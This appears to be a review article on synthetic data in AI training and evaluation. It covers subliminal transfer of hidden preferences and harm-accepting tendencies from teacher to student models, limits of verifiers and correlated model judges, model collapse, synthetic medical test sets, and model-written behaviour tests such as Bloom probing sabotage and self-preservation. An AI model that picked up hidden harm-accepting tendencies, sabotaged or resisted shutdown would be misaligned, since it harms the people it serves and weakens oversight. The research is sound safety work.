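| None | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

The preference was strong only when the same name appeared in training and testing. When Nief and colleagues switched the adapter off at the word "Qwen" and left it on everywhere else, most of the effect disappeared. The preference seems to have become tied to words that were present throughout the student's training. This is reassuring because the preference is weaker under other prompts, but it also means that a test with a different prompt could miss it.

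However, the effect can also occur without LoRA. Tang and colleagues found it in Pythia-160M, a small open model, after adjusting all its weights with a basic training algorithm. Nief and colleagues could not examine OpenAI's fine-tuning method, so their results do not explain why the effect was so consistent in GPT-4.1.

Tang and colleagues also found that the teacher and student don't need to share their starting weights. They trained many pairs of Pythia models on number lists under different settings and counted how often the student's preference was stronger than any control student's.

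| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

The last column omits runs in which the student did not exceed the controls, so the typical effect between unrelated models was even smaller than the column shows. The effect therefore does not require shared starting weights, but they made it much stronger in these models.

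Part of the signal was how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues built artificial lists by drawing numbers at random at the teacher's rates. In Pythia models, these lists transmitted 40% to 92% as much of the preference as the real ones. In four larger models from another family, they transmitted only 5% to 36% as much.

Other methods transmit preferences more reliably. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes altering the teacher's internal activity directly instead of prompting it. This could make students favour specific multi-word phrases. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports transfer through an unrelated task combining images and numbers, and the effect grew with the amount of training data. Developers may be able to limit the problem during training. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a method that reduced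 the transfer of animal preferences while keeping much of the improvement on the intended task.

### Correct answers that change behaviour

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, studied a student model that learns from a teacher's worked answers to science questions, a more realistic case than training on lists of random numbers. They used 22 short scenarios to train one version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid it. They tested both on ManagerBench, where a model acts as a manager and must choose between advancing its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The first version avoided harm in 25% of the benchmark's scenarios and the second in 56%, compared with 51% for the original. Their scores on tests of knowledge and of refusing harmful requests did not change significantly.

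The teachers then answered 16,364 questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every teacher answered correctly at least once, and trained each student on one teacher's correct answers. For some questions, another model judged whether the answer was right. The students therefore saw the same questions with correct final answers, and no requests for anything harmful. The table shows how often two of the students avoided harm.

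| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Unaltered teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 46% | 59% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28% | 45% | 52% |

Qwen2.5-7B is a different base model from the teachers but belongs to the same family. Granite comes from IBM, so its result is better evidence that tendencies can pass between families. Ministral-8B also shifted in the expected directions despite showing almost no effect in the number experiments, which suggests that a model barely affected by one kind of transfer may still be affected by the other.

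The differences between the teachers' answers were small. At about 2% of positions, the teacher that wrote the answer would have chosen the word used there, but the other teacher would have chosen a different one. The words at these positions were often ordinary, such as "how" or "rather". When Tang and Yen left these positions out of training, the gap between the two students shrank by 29% for Qwen2.5-7B and 59% for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not have this effect.

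This would have been a poor safeguard for Qwen2.5-7B. The gap between its two students narrowed because the student of the harm-avoiding teacher became less careful, falling from 59% to 51%, while the student of the harm-accepting teacher barely changed, at 32%. Finding the positions also requires a second teacher with the opposite tendency, which a developer would not normally have.

The difference also remained when another model reworded the answers. It remained after preference optimisation too, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Preference optimisation raised harm avoidance from 31% to 39% in the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher, but to 52% in the student of the unaltered teacher. Supervised training on safety data reduced harm avoidance to 3% in both students.

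Tang and Yen found weaker effects when they repeated the experiment with teachers based on Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. Granite's results hardly varied with the choice of teacher, although the two altered Mistral teachers differed by 27 percentage points, nearly as much as the altered Qwen teachers did. With teachers from either family, the students' compliance with harmful requests showed no consistent pattern. Refusing a dangerous request and putting people's safety before a business goal are evidently different behaviors, so a test of the first can miss a change in the second.

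Cloud, Nief, and Tang and Yen show that a student can acquire a tendency from examples that never mention it, even when the final answers are correct. The strength of the effect varies greatly with the pair of models and, in the number experiments, with the training method and prompt. It is much less clear how often this happens by accident, because the researchers deliberately gave their teachers strong tendencies. A commercial model's leanings may be weaker, and its developer may not know which ones to test for. Tang and Yen also trained their students with adapters, so it is not yet known whether imprinting would survive full fine-tuning, which eliminated the effect in Nief's experiments.

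## Whether filtering and checking keep errors out

Tang and Yen's student models became more willing to accept harm after training on answers that had all passed a correctness check. A check removes only the faults it tests for. It can work very well against those faults, and much of the success of synthetic data in mathematics and programming depends on such checks. Checking works less well when the verifier misses the same errors that the generator tends to make.

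### What a verifier adds

A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects generated examples, such as a person, a test program or another model. Its verdicts add information if they depend on something the generator has not learned, such as the result of running a program. Rejecting examples at random would leave the remaining ones no better on average.

Suppose a generator answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. A verifier that accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones would keep 540 right answers and 80 wrong ones. Filtering would therefore raise the share of right answers from 60% to 87%.

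Now suppose that 100 of the 400 wrong answers contain the same mistake, and that the verifier accepts 80% of those.

| | Generated | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 540 |
| The recurring mistake | 100 | 80 |
| Other wrong answers | 300 | 60 |

The accepted data is now 79% right, but the recurring mistake has grown from 25% of the errors to 57%. Its share of all the data has also risen, from 10% to 12%, because the verifier accepts it more often than it accepts the average answer.

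The verifier's overall accuracy can hide this problem. If it accepted 80% of the recurring mistakes and rejected every other wrong answer, it would still accept 20% of wrong answers overall, and the data would still be 87% right. But every remaining error would be the same mistake, which a student model can't average out.

### How accurate the verifier must be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how bad a verifier can be before filtering fails. They considered a student that learns to choose between two labels from unlimited synthetic examples, of which a share p have the wrong label. The verifier keeps correct labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. They proved that the student matches the best possible classifier if p is below

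p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ),

and learns the exact opposite of the right answers if p is above it. The student succeeds, in other words, when the accepted correct labels outnumber the accepted wrong ones. Without a filter, p* is 0.5. With the verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, it is 0.82.

The proof assumes simple data, such as two bell-shaped clusters, and a verifier that judges each example independently. It also uses average rates, but for questions that attract the recurring mistake, ψ is 0.8 and the formula gives 0.53, hardly better than no filter.

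Feng and colleagues then trained a small model to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices. The model's top answer was within 1% of the correct value for 20% of problems. For 60% of problems, at least one of its top 50 answers was that close, but the model's own probabilities didn't help identify it. New models trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the original model, which had trained on 200,000 correct ones. Using a perfect verifier almost doubled the accuracy. With a verifier that let through about half of the wrong answers, the new model still matched the original.

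The same researchers had Llama 2 summarise news articles and kept the one-eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. A model trained on those scored higher, by the same measure of shared words, than one trained on all the human summaries. But this filter requires a human summary of every article, so it does not remove the need for labels. When Llama 3 selected the summaries instead, the results were about as good as with random selection, although Llama 3 was better at summarising than Llama 2. Llama 2's own selections worked better, perhaps because it favoured examples that were easy to learn from.

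### Many rounds of checking

Repeated filtering pulls a model towards the verifier's estimate of the answer. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved this for linear regression, with a verifier that accepts examples roughly consistent with that estimate. If the amount of data grows from round to round, the model converges to the verifier's estimate. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change what the model converges to.

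Suppose the true value is 10 and the verifier's estimate is 11. The model starts at 6 and moves halfway to the verifier's estimate each round. It goes to 8.5, then 9.75, then 10.38, and approaches 11. Its error falls from 4 to 0.25 in two rounds and then grows toward 1. A developer who saw only the first two rounds would expect further gains.

Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits. For each round of retraining, a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits selected the most realistic 10% of the generator's output. After 40 rounds, the distance between generated and real images was 21.2 on a standard scale, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000. Without the verifier, the images became much worse. Verifiers trained on fewer real digits produced smaller gains, some of which later reversed. The extra information came from the 60,000 digits used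 to train the verifier.

Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, describe a procedure that can keep improving a model until it answers almost every question correctly.

1. The model writes several answers to each question, and a check keeps the right ones.
2. An outside source, such as a group of annotators, answers the questions for which the model produced no right answer. Nobody needs to check these answers.
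3. The model trains on the new data together with all the earlier data, and the process repeats.

The proof requires a check that makes no mistakes and a model that fits its training data exactly. The outside source must also answer at least a share β of the remaining questions correctly in every round. If its answers have little enough weight in training, the model's error falls below ε after about

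(log(2/ε) + 2)/β + 1

rounds. With β at 10% and a target error of 1%, that is 74 rounds. The condition on β is demanding, because the questions that remain are the hard ones. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that annotators who can answer only easy questions would soon fail to meet it.

They tested the idea for five rounds on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The table shows the model's accuracy on new mathematics problems and the share of its programming training problems that it solved at least once in 32 attempts.

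| Training data | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 69.8% |
| Own answers, unchecked | 15.3% | 39.6% |
| Own answers, checked | 37.1% | 69.0% |
| Checked answers and outside answers | 44.6% | 84.0% |

With checking alone, the share of programming problems in the training set that the model solved on a single attempt rose from 23% to 63%, but the share it could solve at all did not grow. Outside answers did raise the share it could solve at all. They came from the original Gemma model, which made extra attempts at the hard problems while a check picked out the successful ones. The gain therefore came from concentrating effort on the problems the model had failed to solve, not from human knowledge.

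### Which verifiers make different mistakes

Proof checkers and program tests are the most independent verifiers because their results follow from fixed rules, not from anything the generator learned. But they check only what someone has specified, so a faulty program can pass incomplete tests.

Human experts are less independent checks, because models learn from human writing and may repeat human misconceptions. Experts are also slow and disagree with each other. But they know things that aren't in the training data, and in medicine there is often no better option, since no program can prove that an X-ray shows pneumonia.

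Other models are the cheapest general-purpose verifiers, but usually the least independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
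|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

The chance figures assume that models are equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and a few questions may have the wrong answer marked as correct, so even independent models would agree more often than these figures suggest. Agreement on a wrong answer is still a problem, whatever its cause, because a verifier that favors the same wrong answer as the generator will accept it.

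Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that corrects for accuracy, since two good models will often agree simply because both are right:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. If two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, they should agree on about 65% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.42, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

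Goel and colleagues found that κ rose with accuracy among 130 models, even though they compared only models from different developers. They also had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. After controlling for accuracy, they found that the judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves.

Differences between models can be useful in training. In another experiment, small models labelled data for larger ones. The small models were about 4 percentage points more accurate at the start, yet the larger models improved by an average of 7 points. They gained most on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes. This correlation does not prove that the differences caused the gain.

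Adding more model verifiers helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for this is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of judges and r the correlation. With r at 0.21, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. Using a different type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a commercial model built for a different style of grading, though some of these may reflect disagreement among the human raters.

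In the earlier example, suppose a second verifier checks the 680 accepted answers. If it has the same weakness as the first, 86% of the remaining training data is correct, and the recurring mistake makes up 84% of the errors. If it instead rejects 80% of every kind of error, 95% of the remaining data is correct.

### Cases that filters cannot restore

A filter changes how common each kind of example is, but it cannot add a kind that the generator never produces. If the generator never produces cases of pneumomediastinum, for example, the training set will contain none, however many examples the filter accepts. When the generator does produce rare cases, a verifier may reject them because they look unusual.

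In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) studied hospitals and banks that can compare synthetic data only with their own records. They proved that if a filter always favours examples close to a fixed target, variety shrinks towards zero even when all earlier data stays in the training set.

Suppose a filter discards the most unusual 16% of samples from a bell curve. This halves the variance of the rest. If every round adds an equally large filtered batch to the earlier data, round t multiplies the total variance by

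1 − 0.5/(t + 1).

With the filter, about 34% of the original variance is left after ten rounds and 11% after a hundred. Accumulation without the filter preserves almost all of the variance when samples are large. The original data stays in the set, but its share shrinks as each round adds examples that are too similar to one another.

Qiao and colleagues ran an experiment with small photographs in which a filter had only pictures of airplanes as its reference, and airplanes quickly crowded out the other nine classes. They then divided real photographs unevenly among ten parties and used these skewed sets as references. After ten rounds, recall, which measures variety, was 0.48 with random selection but between 0.35 and 0.47 with three standard filters. On photographs of faces, the same filters raised recall from 0.28 to at least 0.46, probably because even a skewed set of faces shows what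 faces have in common.

When all ten parties combined information without exchanging images, recall rose to at least 0.57 on the small photographs and 0.62 on faces. The generators trained without the original images after the first round, so the experiment is harsher than ordinary accumulation, which keeps them.

### Filters that learn, and training that ignores easy words

In *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2025) train a small network as the filter, teaching it to select samples that bring the next model closer to an estimate made from good data. They prove that errors then shrink without the need for ever-larger samples. But the network needs examples already labelled good or bad, and their test used data from a normal distribution, which is far simpler than text or medical images.

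*Let Training Guide Selection* (2026) describes a filter that runs during training. It compares the change each synthetic example would make to the model's parameters with the change real examples would make, and favours synthetic examples whose changes point in a similar direction. This measures an example's usefulness more directly than its realism does. But if the real examples include no children, the comparison gives little basis for judging whether a synthetic image of a child is useful.

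Another approach changes how the model learns and leaves the data alone. *ForTIFAI* (2025), a study since published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the observation that models are more confident about text they generated than about new text. Its method, truncated cross-entropy, ignores tokens that the model already finds very predictable. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, the training loss is

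−log p if p ≤ γ, and 0 if p > γ,

where γ is a threshold such as 0.9. The model then learns only from tokens it finds less certain, which helps to preserve rare material. With this method, models tolerated 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapsed.

Truncated cross-entropy does not test whether an answer is true, so a wrong answer that the model finds surprising still counts in full. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) retrained a small Qwen model on its own answers for five rounds. Its accuracy hardly changed, but it became overconfident by about 5 percentage points. Truncated cross-entropy prevented the overconfidence but did not make the model noticeably better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones (AUC 0.714, compared with 0.711 at the start).

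Sumit and colleagues also tried keeping only the half of the answers in which the model was most confident, and its overconfidence got worse, though they ran that test only once. Fu, Wang and colleagues had proved that selection by a model's own confidence prevents collapse under certain conditions, but a model that avoids collapse can still become more confident in its mistakes.

### Finding synthetic text in a corpus

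Developers may want to know how much of the text they collect from the web is synthetic before they train on it. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole collection at once, which is easier than classifying single documents because errors partly average out. It uses three statistics: the variety of words, how quickly phrases become rarer down a list ranked by frequency, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is. The researchers expect synthetic text to show less variety, fewer rare phrases and less disagreement.

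The score measures how far a collection is from human text written before chatbots became common:

s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)).

Here f is the collection's list of three statistics, μ is their average in the older text, and Σ describes how they normally vary together. A shift in any direction raises the score, which is useful because a simple measure of variety can rise in synthetic text, as it did at first in He and colleagues' clinical notes.

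A developer then chooses a threshold meant to flag a small share of clean collections, such as 5%. One simple method of setting the threshold flagged about four times as many clean collections as intended. Calibrating it on a separate set of clean text brought the rate close to the target. Legal documents, clinical notes and computer code are naturally repetitive, so each needs its own calibration.

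Watermarks, hidden patterns that a generator adds to its output, could make synthetic data easier to detect. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists them among the proposed remedies, but watermarks work only if the generator's developer adds them.

Developers also cannot tell whether text is harmful just by detecting that it is synthetic. A filter that removed all synthetic text would discard the rephrased web pages that improved models in Kang's and Niklaus's experiments. When Myakala and colleagues fine-tuned a model on contaminated text, they found no loss of accuracy due to the contamination, so they could not test whether removing it helps. Their experiments were small and used text from a single generation of models, which may have milder effects than text produced over many generations. They also found that removing more text than was actually synthetic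 is risky, and a developer who does not know the true share could easily do this.

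## Synthetic test sets for medical models

Checking a medical classifier requires real cases, and for small groups of patients a hospital may have too few. Suppose a classifier is right about 85% of 50 patients from a minority group. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about

±1.96 √(0.85 × 0.15 / 50),

or 10 percentage points either way, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 95%. For the difference between two such groups, the margin is about 14 points. An audit looking for a gap of 5 points could easily miss it, or find one that does not exist. Narrowing the margin for one group to 2 points would take about 1,200 patients.

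Some researchers propose generating the missing patients. With 50,000 generated patients, the same formula gives a margin of error of only 0.3 points. But that margin covers only the chance variation in drawing cases from the generator, not any errors in the generator itself. For this reason, the review *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that treating synthetic data as real produces bias and badly miscalibrated confidence intervals. Generated patients improve a test only if the generator's errors are smaller than the sampling error they replace.

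### Borrowing from larger groups

The best-known version of the idea comes from *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023). The paper uses tables of records, such as census data and the symptoms of Covid-19 patients in Brazil. Its method has three steps.

1. They train a generator on the whole real test set, including the larger groups.
2. They generate as many records for each small group as the largest group has in the test set.
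3. They run the finished classifier on the generated records and compare its predictions with the generated labels.

As in bootstrapped augmentation, the generated records contain no more information than the real ones, so any improvement comes from smoothing. If age affects an outcome in much the same way in every ethnic group, the generator can learn that effect from all the groups' records and apply it to a group with few members.

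The researchers measured the benefit by treating the classifier's accuracy on a much larger held-out set of real records as the truth. For groups defined by two characteristics, such as young women, estimates from the small real test set were off by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for the generated records. That is a large improvement, but an error of 12 points could still hide most of the gaps an audit looks for.

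The researchers also estimate the uncertainty of the method by training several generators from different random starting points, testing the classifier on each one's output, and reporting the average score plus or minus two standard deviations. With five or ten generators, these intervals were narrower than intervals from resampling the real records and contained the true accuracy more often. But they reflect only differences between generators, so if all the generators have the same flaw, the interval will be narrow and miss the true accuracy.

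An experiment in the paper's appendix shows how consistent such a mistake can be. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, for five racial groups and three types of generator.

| Group's share of records | CTGAN | Normalizing flow | TVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 0.3 | 16.3 | 25.9 |
| 9% | 17.6 | 26.4 | 35.4 |
| 3% | 3.0 | 20.5 | 24.1 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 27.1 | 33.0 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 26.0 | 37.7 |

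CTGAN, the generator in the main experiments, did well for four groups but was off by 17.6 points for the second largest, and that error varied by only about 0.3 points. This group had about 190 people in the test set of 2,100 records. That is enough to measure an accuracy of 85% to within about 5 points without a generator, so the real records probably gave a better estimate for this group.

The other two generators were too inaccurate to use for any group. CTGAN did score best of the three on a standard measure of similarity to real records, but the normalizing flow scored only slightly worse.

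van Breugel and colleagues also describe when the method is not worth using. With plenty of real records, it adds cost without improving the estimate. With fewer than ten from a group, the intervals were 10 to 20 points wide, which they regard as a sign to collect more data.

### How wrong a generated test can be

Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, point out that earlier methods came without theoretical guarantees. They derive limits on the error by dividing all possible cases into small regions. Let pᵢ be the share of real cases in region i, and dᵢ the average difference between the classifier's loss on a generated case and on a real one there. If the generator produces each kind of case at its real rate, a simplified version of their result is

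|true error − error on generated cases| ≤ Σ pᵢdᵢ.

A generator can satisfy this limit for patients overall and still be useless for an audit. Suppose a rare group makes up 2% of patients and has a dᵢ of 0.5. It adds only 0.01 to the limit for all patients, but the limit for the group alone is 0.5, which is almost no guarantee. Estimating dᵢ also requires real cases from the group. If the generator never produces a certain kind of case, the limit does not apply because its condition on rates fails.

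### Predicting performance in another country

A hospital may want to know how a classifier will perform on patients unlike its own. van Breugel and colleagues assume that it knows a few facts about the new population, such as patients' ages. They draw those values from the new population and have the generator fill in the rest:

p_new(known, rest) = p_new(known) × p_old(rest | known).

This assumes that the known characteristics are related to everything else in the same way in both places.

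One test of the method used American prostate cancer records to predict how accurate seven classifiers would be on British patients. Estimates from the generated records were off by an average of 2.3 percentage points. Estimates from the American test set were off by 25.8 points, or 18.0 after the researchers resampled it to resemble the British patients. The estimates from the generated records also ranked the classifiers correctly. They were less accurate when only one characteristic of the British patients was known, because the method's assumption did not hold.

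This is strong evidence that the method can work, but the test left out an important difference between populations, their death rates. The researchers selected patients so that half of those in each country had died, although 94% of the original American patients had survived. If doctors in two countries treated similar patients differently, the generated records would also follow the American pattern, and the error could not be detected from the records alone.

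### Tests in which the generator had seen the answers

In *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025) applied synthetic test sets to intensive care. Their generators produced hourly measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, for a patient's first 24 hours. The classifiers being tested predicted death or a stay of more than three days. The researchers divided patients in two large databases into 32 groups by age, sex and ethnicity.

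Within each group, the researchers used 80% of the real patients as the reference and the other 20% as a small test set. The average error in AUC was 33% to 43% lower with patients from their own generator than with the small real set. For predicting deaths in the smaller database, the error was 0.081 with generated patients and 0.142 with the small real set. The generated patients gave the closer estimate in 72% to 84% of groups. With two other generators, that share ranged from 44% to 72%, so in some cases the small real set was closer more often.

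However, the comparison favours the generators because they were trained on the patients in both real sets. Their training data included the patients whose data defined the right answer and covered five times as many patients as the small test set, so a hospital with only the small set could not have built these generators.

The same researchers used a similar design for chest CT in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*. They trained five classifiers on real slices to recognise COVID-19 and tested them on three sets: a large real set with 71,037 slices from 746 patients, a small real set with 16,761 slices from 187 patients, and a synthetic set as large as the first. They treated results on the large real set as the ground truth.

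The table compares the other two sets with it. Rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the groups in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. A perfect classifier has an MCC of 1.

| Agreement with the large real set | Small real set | Generated set |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, by MCC | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Rank correlation, by share of COVID-19 slices detected | 0.68 | 1.00 |
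| Average error in MCC, groups with under 1,500 slices in the small set | 0.183 | 0.081 |
| Average error in MCC, larger groups | 0.070 | 0.178 |

Scores from the generated set put the groups in exactly the right order even though they were often far off, because the order depends only on which scores are higher. An auditor could therefore use the set to decide which group to investigate first, but not to estimate how badly the classifier serves that group. However, on a third measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, the rank correlation was only 0.43.

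Across all patients, the classifier's accuracy was 99.6% on the small real set and 98.7% on a generated set of the same size, so it made about three times as many mistakes on the generated set. Adjusting the score at which the classifier reports COVID-19 removed almost half of the gap in MCC.

These results have the same weakness as those from intensive care. The generator had trained on 62,829 slices, which the researchers then combined with 24,969 others and divided into the large and small real sets. About 72% of the combined slices were therefore in the generator's training data. No patient was in both real sets, but that does not make either set independent of the generator.

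The perfect ranking is more puzzling because this generator often seemed to miss the requested age band. One possible explanation is that the generator copied features of particular patients from its training data, including features that confused the classifiers. The researchers left tests for such copying to future work.

The numbers of images also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Only seven groups had enough data to rank, and swapping the worst with the fourth worst lowers a rank correlation from 1 to 0.68. The small real set had about 90 slices per patient, so 1,500 slices represent only about 17 people, and slices from one person are very similar. Unexpectedly, the generated set was less accurate for the larger groups, which should be easier for a generator to learn. With so few groups, the apparent crossover at 1,500 slices could be partly due to chance.

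The study used one dataset and one generator, and it did not test the case where a hospital has scans from only 187 patients. Such a hospital could train a generator on those scans, but that generator would be trained on far less data than the one in the study. Or it could use a generator trained elsewhere, but the generated patients might resemble another hospital's more than its own. The experiments by van Breugel and colleagues are more relevant to this hospital because their generator was trained only on the small test set, but they used tables of records, which are much simpler than CT scans.

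Anyone with the 62,829 labelled slices could test a classifier on them directly. A generator is more useful when privacy rules prevent the owner from sharing real scans, as long as it does not reproduce those scans.

### Training and testing with the same generator

A test is even less independent when the same generator produced both the test images and the classifier's training images. *CytoDiff* (2025) describes a generator for microscope images of cells. Some cell types had as few as 16 real images, which would have left only three or four for testing, so the researchers mixed generated images into the test set. Classifiers trained only on generated images then did better than those trained on a mix of real and generated images. The researchers acknowledge that the overlap between the training and test images may partly explain this.

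*Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) found that splitting one generator's output into training and test sets led to overestimates of how well a classifier would do on real data, because both sets contained the same mistakes. Taking the test cases from a different generator reduced this bias, but would not remove bias from mistakes that both generators make.

### Realistic images can make a poor test

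Researchers often judge generated images by how closely they resemble real ones. The most common measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A neural network, usually one trained on ordinary photographs, converts each image into a list of numbers called features. FID then compares the features of the real images (r) with those of the generated ones (g):

‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½).

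Here μ is the mean of the features, Σ is their covariance, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score means the two sets are more alike overall, but it does not measure whether a tumour has the right shape or an image has the right label.

In *Metrics that Matter*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested FID and many other measures by altering real brain scans in known ways. They also had a segmentation model outline tumours or blood vessels and another model predict how accurate the outlines were. The table shows three of the tests.

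| Change to the scans | FID and similar distances | Predicted accuracy of the outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring the edges of tumours | Almost no change | Fell from 0.948 to 0.845 |
| Replacing 45% of scans with copies of training images | Improved | 0.907 before, 0.909 after |
| Removing the rarest pattern of arteries | Improved | 0.907 before, 0.904 after |

The distances did not detect damage that could matter to a surgeon, and they scored both copying and the loss of a rare group as improvements. The segmentation test detected the blurred tumours but not the missing arteries, so it would not be enough either. Its scores were a model's predictions, and the study covered only brain scans. Even so, a test set with a good FID could lack the patients an audit needs. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) likewise found that choosing images by a single overall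 FID score did not work for every diagnosis.

The most realistic data is not always the best for testing. In the intensive-care experiments of Ibrahim and colleagues, a generator called TimeDiff produced the records that were hardest to tell from real ones, but records from the researchers' own generator gave more accurate test scores. Data that works well for training can also work less well for testing. For predicting deaths in the larger database, training on TimeDiff's records changed a classifier's AUC by only 0.003, while testing on them gave a result that was off by 0.019. The researchers suggest that generators smooth out unusual cases, which a classifier can adapt to during training but not afterward.

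Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration developed software, described in *Beyond Fidelity*, that reports several aspects of synthetic data quality separately. One set of generated tissue images closely resembled the real ones, but 44% of the accompanying information was missing, compared with 12% for the real images. An auditor cannot compare age groups if the ages are missing. Kahaki and colleagues caution that even these scores do not establish that images are clinically valid.

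Expert judgement of realism has similar limits. The Radiological Society of North America's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* describes a 2026 study in which 17 radiologists examined 264 X-rays, half of them generated. When the radiologists did not know the study's purpose, only 41% noticed the images made by ChatGPT. Once they knew that some images were generated, they distinguished these from real ones with 75% accuracy on average. For chest X-rays from RoentGen, a specialist generator, individual accuracy ranged from 62% to 78%.

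The radiologists judged whether an X-ray was real, not whether it showed the disease on its label. An image of pneumothorax labeled "pneumomediastinum" could look real and still be a bad test case. The study's lead author, Mickael Tordjman, said that generated X-rays often look too perfect, with very smooth bones and unusually clean fractures. If real fractures are less distinct, a classifier could find every fracture in a generated test set and still miss many in patients.

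## Test questions written and graded by language models

In tests of language models, one model may write the questions, supply the correct answers and grade the replies. Each job has its own typical error. In a test of medical knowledge, a model that writes the questions may leave out rare conditions such as pneumomediastinum, or may ask only questions that every model can answer. A model that supplies the answers may record a wrong one, so that correct replies lose marks. A model that grades the replies may give one a higher score because of its style.

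### Why developers let models write tests

Perez and colleagues did much to establish the practice with *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They used language models to write 154 test sets, including some on behaviours such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Crowd workers rated the questions as highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels, sometimes more than for similar human-written sets. But rating questions one at a time cannot show whether the whole set is missing a topic.

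Using language models to write and grade tests is appealing largely because it is fast. Anthropic points out that tests take a long time to build and then go out of date, because their questions leak into training data or become too easy for newer models. Its tool Petri holds conversations with a model, simulating both the user and any software tools. Model judges then pick out the most worrying conversations for people to read. In a first trial, Anthropic ran Petri on 14 models with 111 instructions about what to investigate.

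Petri searches for unexpected problems, while a companion tool measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes the companion tool's four steps.

1. A model reads a description of the behaviour, with any example conversations, and works out what the test should measure.
2. It invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out.
3. It plays the user, and any software tools, in conversation with the model under test.
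4. A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared.

Gupta and colleagues needed only a few days to produce tests of four behaviours, including sabotage and self-preservation, and they ran the tests on 16 models. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

Bloom's developers tested the tool by giving Claude models hidden instructions to behave oddly in one of ten ways, then comparing each with the same model without the instruction. Bloom's scores distinguished the instructed model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten behaviors. The exception was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often. An explicit instruction probably produces a stronger tendency than most that arise by accident in training, so this test is weaker evidence that Bloom can detect subtle tendencies.

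The researchers also scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. With so few conversations, the true figure for Opus could plausibly be between about 0.74 and 0.93. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which may partly explain why the two matched the human scores best.

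### Which questions get asked

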